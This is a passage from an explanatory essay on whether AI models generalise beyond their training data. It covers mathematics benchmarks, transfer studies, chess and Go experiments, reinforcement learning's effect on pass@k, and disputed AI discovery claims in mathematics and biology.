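Open mathematical problems also avoid contamination, because no one can train a model on a solution that doesn't exist yet. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of them. For example, he and Ernst Straus conjectured that 4/n is a sum of three fractions of the form 1/x for every whole number n above 1. For n = 5, one answer is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Understanding the conjecture takes only school arithmetic, but a proof has to cover every n.

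*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step of a proof, so a persuasive but faulty argument fails. Five models each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%.

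Epoch AI records that people and AI systems had solved a total of 17 of the problems by late October, all after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had tested. People or AI systems could therefore solve at least 15 problems that Astra failed to solve in the official run, perhaps with more money or several attempts. Each model had one attempt per problem and at most 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the benchmark is meant to measure what a model can do alone on a fixed budget, so the 3% is not an upper limit on what AI can do in mathematics.

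An unsolved problem in a known field is a new domain only in a limited sense. The definitions and rules of proof are already established, and a model has been trained on thousands of proofs about similar objects. The model still has to find a particular chain of steps, and until a proof exists, nobody can tell whether those steps will combine known methods in a new way or require an idea that nobody has had.

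ARC-AGI-3 and the Erdős problems are therefore difficult for almost opposite reasons. A player of ls20 has to work out the rules, though most of them are simple once found. The rules of mathematics are already known, but generations of experts have failed to solve the Erdős problems. A low score on them is poor evidence that models fail in unfamiliar domains, because nearly every human would score zero.

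### Does training in one subject help in another?

Unlike tests of finished models, experiments on capability transfer can show which part of the training produced a success, because researchers train a model on one subject and measure how its scores change in others.

In 2025 Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li and colleagues trained copies of the same 14-billion-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions, and another by reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics. The reinforcement-learning copy also improved on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and programming, and broadly kept its ability to follow instructions and answer questions about a conversation. The imitation copy gained less on other reasoning tasks and got worse at many tasks that needed little reasoning.

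Their analysis suggests this is because imitation changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement learning changed far fewer and left most of the model's behaviour as it was. They also compared more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

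Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues, also in 2025, used reinforcement learning in six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from a different area. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only when the model trained on those areas. The researchers connect this with pre-training, where mathematics, code and science are common and the other three are rare.

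These results count against the expectation that skill in mathematics spreads to everything, because it transferred least to the less familiar subjects, which are the better stand-ins for a new domain. It transferred most to subjects the model had already read a great deal about, where the extra training may have made existing knowledge easier to use.

Code in pre-training also has mixed effects. In 2024 Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen varied the share of code in the training data of otherwise similar models. More code helped with arithmetic and with turning sentences into structured formulas, but it could harm performance on tasks that depended on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. When code replaces ordinary text, the model is trained on less text about the world, which explains some of the harm.

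These results fit the idea that learning one task improves performance on others that share its subproblems. Writing a program and turning a sentence into a formula both require keeping track of nested parts, but learning to do either helps little with the past tense of irregular verbs.

### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Some of the clearest failures involve familiar subjects. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, the ecologist Thomas O'Shea-Wheller says that a model trained on stock photographs of cats will do well on other stock photographs but won't be effective at detecting cats in the wild. He and Katie Murray argue that scores on standard image collections are weak evidence of how a model will perform at a new site. Murray adds that a model may give wrong answers with high confidence. The weather model did this with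 the strongest cyclones.

In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues measured the problem that the cat illustrates, using a model that identified animals in pictures from automatic cameras. Its score, averaged over the species, was 47% on new pictures from cameras in the training data and 31% on pictures from other cameras. Missed animals and false identifications both lower the score. An automatic camera photographs the same patch of ground for months, so a model can learn to connect a species with a particular bush that is missing at other sites.

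Astra can master a game with invented rules while the wildlife model fails to recognise an ordinary animal, but the two tests differ in more than difficulty. Astra is a vastly larger model with much broader training, and it can press a key, see the result and correct itself. The wildlife model has to answer at once from a single picture and gets no feedback. Ecologists can make up for some of this by labelling pictures from the new site and training the model further on them. O'Shea-Wheller advises testing a model in the setting where people intend to use it.

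### Two drives on Mars

Two drives by NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars seem to be an example of a model generalising beyond the Earth. According to NASA's account of January 2026, the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. Claude studied orbital pictures and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out a series of points for the rover to follow. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

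The model was useful, but Mars was not very new to it. Spacecraft have photographed the planet from orbit since the 1970s, and Perseverance had been driving there for almost five years. Much of what was learned is public, including maps and scientific papers, and the engineers also gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. A steep slope is dangerous on Mars for much the same reasons as on Earth. At most, Claude had to apply well-known rules to a new stretch of ground.

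According to Anthropic's account, the engineers made small changes to the route, partly because photographs from the ground showed some sand ripples more clearly than the pictures from orbit did. An unfamiliar condition would be one that neither the pictures nor earlier drives had revealed. In 2009, for example, the rover Spirit broke through a crust and got stuck in the soft sand underneath, although experienced people had planned its route. The Perseverance drives didn't test whether a model could cope with something like that, and engineers had good reason to avoid it.

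### What each side can claim

Optimists can cite Astra's results as strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can acquire a skill its training data didn't contain. The rules of the private games were not in any public text, and Astra found them in fewer actions than most of the people who finished the same levels. Progress has also been much faster than informed observers expected. In spring 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 paper described machines that adapt very efficiently to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as well outside our reach. Astra hasn't produced such innovation, but within months it had closed what the same paper presented as a major gap between AI and people.

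Sceptics can reply that the games are evidence only that models can learn about a new world after encountering it, when that world is built from familiar parts, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra had practised. The games therefore don't refute the recombination claim. The wildlife camera results directly support the claim that performance falls with distance from the training data, as does the finding that reinforcement learning transfers poorly to subjects that were rare in pre-training. But any sceptic who predicted that models would fail at every game with undisclosed rules was wrong.

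In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few people would make. So neither a silly mistake nor an excellent score on one type of task proves whether a system has general ability. In humans, skill at abstract puzzles may go together with other abilities, so an employer can learn something about a person from a puzzle test. Researchers would have to show separately that the same abilities go together in a model before using a high ARC-AGI-3 score to predict how it would do in an unfamiliar science.

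## How a model can surpass the people whose data it learned from

A model can outperform everyone who supplied its training data without entering a new domain. For example, a model trained on the chess games of weak players might learn to beat all of those players, but it would still be working in the domain it was trained on.

A model could surpass the people it learned from by cancelling out their individual mistakes, by combining knowledge that no single person has, or by getting feedback from something other than people. These three ways differ in how far beyond its data they can take the model.

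### Cancelling errors

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number n of experts who are each right with probability p, the same reasoning gives

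P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of n. With eleven experts the result is about 92%.

Majority voting can't correct errors that all the experts share. Suppose every expert gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and answers 87.5% of the rest correctly. Each expert then scores 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%, but the majority can never score more than 80%.

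| Experts | All errors independent | One question in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Voting also lowers accuracy when each expert is wrong more often than right. If three people are each independently right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

A language model can hold something like a vote without anyone counting. It learns how often people give each answer, and a setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly it favours the most common one. In the usual form, an answer y with probability p(y) gets the new probability

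p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(z)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the rest divide equally among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1 the model copies these proportions and plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero almost always. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, a low temperature ensures that the model nearly always makes it too.

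Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess in which neither player was rated above a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, written as text, without the rules or any view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

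At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less. They compare a player rated 1000 to a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but don't think the same comparison holds between 1500 and 2000. They found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the limit rose. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so that may be about as well as a model of this size can play without seeing the board.

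The model needed a low temperature to surpass the players it learned from. A model that copies several players perfectly plays the average of their strategies, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, the model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average across positions, but by more than 5 in some. That fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder at an important moment, and that different players blunder in different places.

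A model can surpass its teachers this way, but only by removing their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. In 2025, Natalie Abreu, Edwin Zhang and others followed up the work with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial collection of facts. They distinguished removing errors from choosing the right expert for each question and from answering questions that no expert could.

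### Combining what different people know

People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the most likely answer to each question will tend to answer like a hydrologist when the subject is water and like an entomologist when it is insects. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that such a model can outperform every individual across a range of subjects even if it knows only what specialists already know. He reserves the term "super-strong" for an AI that beats even the best person on each question.

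His mathematical model shows how imitation might achieve that. Each question has features q that are either +1 or −1, and the true answer is

a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + q₃w₃

where the numbers w are facts about the world that nobody knows at first. Crop yields make a convenient illustration. One farmer gets 8 tonnes from a field that she waters and fertilises, and 4 tonnes from a field that she only fertilises, so she knows that watering adds 4. Another gets 8 tonnes with both treatments and 6 with water alone, so he knows that fertiliser adds 2. Neither has tried a field with no treatment at all. A model trained on both sets of records can work out that it should yield 8 − 4 − 2 = 2 tonnes. (In the formula, w is 5, 2 and 1, and the question is +1, −1, −1.)

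This inference depends on the two effects adding up, an assumption Cunningham builds into the model. If fertiliser does nothing for dry soil, the untreated field will yield 4 tonnes, and the farmers' records fit that rule just as well. A model can therefore extend its knowledge to new combinations of familiar things, but it needs a suitable inductive bias to get them right.

Don Swanson, an information scientist, showed in 1986 that published knowledge contains such gaps. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have viscous blood. Almost nobody had read both sets of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A model trained on both sets is well placed to make this kind of connection, though in 2023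 Cunningham couldn't name a definite question that a language model could answer and no person could.

Newer results are better candidates. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of its models' results on long-open problems. According to Scientific American, experts who studied the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical literature without properly citing them. Failing to cite them properly is poor scholarship, but solving an open problem by joining existing ideas is what we would expect from this route. A result from May looks less like recombination. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician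 who credited the model with original ideas, and another, Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed.

A model can also do worse than the people it imitates. If people write down only part of what they have observed, the model has less information than they do. If the two farmers also published guesses about fields they had never tried, the model would mix each farmer's guesses with the other's measurements. Cunningham concludes that language models work well largely because people tend to write about subjects they understand. He expects the models to do worse on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people are often the least accurate.

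The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that human ability doesn't limit a model in principle, because text contains information about the world as well as about the people who wrote it. The internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. To predict every move in them, a model would have to play as well as Stockfish, even though a person uploaded the games. One commenter gives the results sections of scientific papers as another example, since researchers wouldn't have needed to run the experiments if they could have predicted the results. This is the same idea as the thought experiment about Brahe's journal.

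Other commenters object that an incentive to learn something isn't the same as learning it. One says the hard part is separating signal from noise, and that even a good collection of chess games hadn't produced human-level play without reinforcement learning. Another thinks people often say "GPT-8 cannot exceed human capacity" when they mean that a bigger version of GPT-3 wouldn't become generally intelligent. The second claim could be true even though the first is false in principle. The essay allows that a language model's architecture may be incapable of superhuman chess.

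In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to testing the essay's example. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves. Without searching ahead, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Human skill was not its limit, but it still played worse than Stockfish, and it could be trained this way only because people had already built Stockfish.

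A model that has learned more than the people whose data it was trained on may not show it when asked. Cunningham imagines a model that has found a pattern unknown to astronomers in astronomical records. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it might answer as an astronomer would, but it might give the true position if asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because it is then predicting an observation rather than an opinion.

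One of the commenters also warns that when people supply the feedback, a model can improve only as far as their intelligence allows. But people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, so a model trained on their judgements can still surpass them at producing it. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that readers preferred to human ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may have had different goals. To surpass people's ability to judge the work, a model needs feedback from something other than human opinion.

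### Feedback that doesn't come from people

If Anyone Builds It cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, as direct evidence that an AI trained on human data can surpass humans. But AlphaGo did more than imitate people. It first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself, with the rules of Go determining the winner. It also searched ahead during games. In its second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Imitation at low temperature would almost never produce such a move, because it favours the moves people play most often.

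DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting what professionals would play but was a weaker player.

Self-play works so well in Go partly because the model's opponent is always as strong as it is. Every game has a winner, so even a very weak model produces wins to learn from, and the games get harder as it improves. The feedback is also exactly right, because the same rules decide who wins in training and in real games.

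Superhuman skill at Go doesn't guarantee good play in unusual positions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned by playing itself. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, mainly by surrounding a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games with it. Such rings had presumably been rare in KataGo's millions of training games.

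### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Language models get similar feedback when developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

The dispute is largely about a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

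pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice, researchers record n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 15.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from about 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

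Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the originals overtook them when given enough attempts. The originals could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Training on a stronger model's written solutions widened that range.

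One difficulty with this evidence is that a model can guess the right answer by luck. The answer to some competition problems is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues did check some of the reasoning by hand, and programs that have to pass a set of tests are much harder to guess. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied with a stricter measure, which counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained models kept their lead in mathematics even with many attempts.

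In another reply, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer and on more varied tasks. The training ran for more than 2,000 steps and covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model could solve some kinds of problem that the original had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. In some areas of mathematics where the original was already good, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

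Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test, using invented operations on strings of letters much like those in Zhao and colleagues' puzzles. Their model first learned each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught it to solve longer chains than any it had practised, but imitating correct solutions to the same pairs did not. Reinforcement learning on single operations didn't help with chains either.

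These results conflict less than they seem to. A language model gives every text some probability, so in a trivial sense the original model can already produce every proof. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning that raises this to 90% has made it more reliable. If it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, nobody would ever have seen a success, and it is more natural to say that a model raised to 90% has gained an ability. But reinforcement learning can reward only successes that happen. At one in a trillion, a million attempts would almost certainly all fail, and the model would learn nothing. It would first need easier problems or credit for partial success. A Go program that learns by playing itself gets such intermediate steps because its opponent is always as strong as it is.

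The mathematical results of 2026 make it less plausible that reinforcement learning only refines abilities a model already had, since it seems unlikely that a model trained just to predict text would often find a disproof that mathematicians had failed to find for 80 years. The results aren't conclusive, because outsiders can't compare the model with its version from before reinforcement learning, and other changes in training may explain the improvement.

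### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of the problems.

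A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the flaws in its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, says outside experts found them.

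By late November, about 42% of the main results had machine-checked proofs in Lean. A Lean proof is very strong evidence, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

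Checking the papers will be slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered seven relevant, but only one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Unclear writing makes checking harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

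A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the list didn't know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The Lean-checked results from 2026 are still good evidence that a model can go beyond what the people it learned from had proved. They are weaker evidence about new domains because, like the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, they belong to known fields.

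### An enzyme system with two claimed discoverers

In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a biological discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 copies of Claude had spent 21 hours searching public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

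One of the 20, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme was already known. The claimed discovery is that a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units lie next to the enzyme's gene. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the raw DNA. Ordinary search software looks only for features someone has specified in advance, so it would have missed them.

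Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. In the Russian outlet The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, and worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations,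 and that its biologists have no access to them.

If Mestre's dates are right, Claude was not the first to find the system. It may still have found it independently, but outsiders can't check that without access to the training data. The discovery's importance is also uncertain, because nobody knows what ART does and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic released it. Laboratory tests suggest that the repeats produce a set of distinct RNA molecules, which might make the system programmable, like CRISPR. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

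Whoever deserves the credit, the DNA sequences were already in a database. Other people had collected and sequenced the viruses, and Claude's contribution was to notice something in their measurements.

### What feedback costs

AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second during its three days of training. A laboratory that ran one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to collect as many results. Feedback is easiest to get where a computer can supply it exactly, as in board games, formal proofs and software with good tests, and these are the areas where models have most surpassed the people they learned from.

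Biology is slower and less predictable. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic reports laboratory tests of proteins that its models designed for 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the success rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target. Where every design failed, the next improvement depends on more laboratory work or on people who understand why the designs failed.

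A simulator can make feedback easy to get again, but it teaches a model the simulator's rules. If those rules are wrong about the new domain, more practice will only make the model better at the wrong task. Designers can build an accurate simulator of a rover on Mars because spacecraft have measured the planet's gravity, air and soil. But nobody has sampled the ocean that probably lies under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. NASA's Europa Clipper, which launched in October 2024, should reach Jupiter in 2030, but it will only fly past the moon. A model could work out which measurements would best distinguish between theories of the ocean's chemistry, but it can't find out which theory is right without those measurements.
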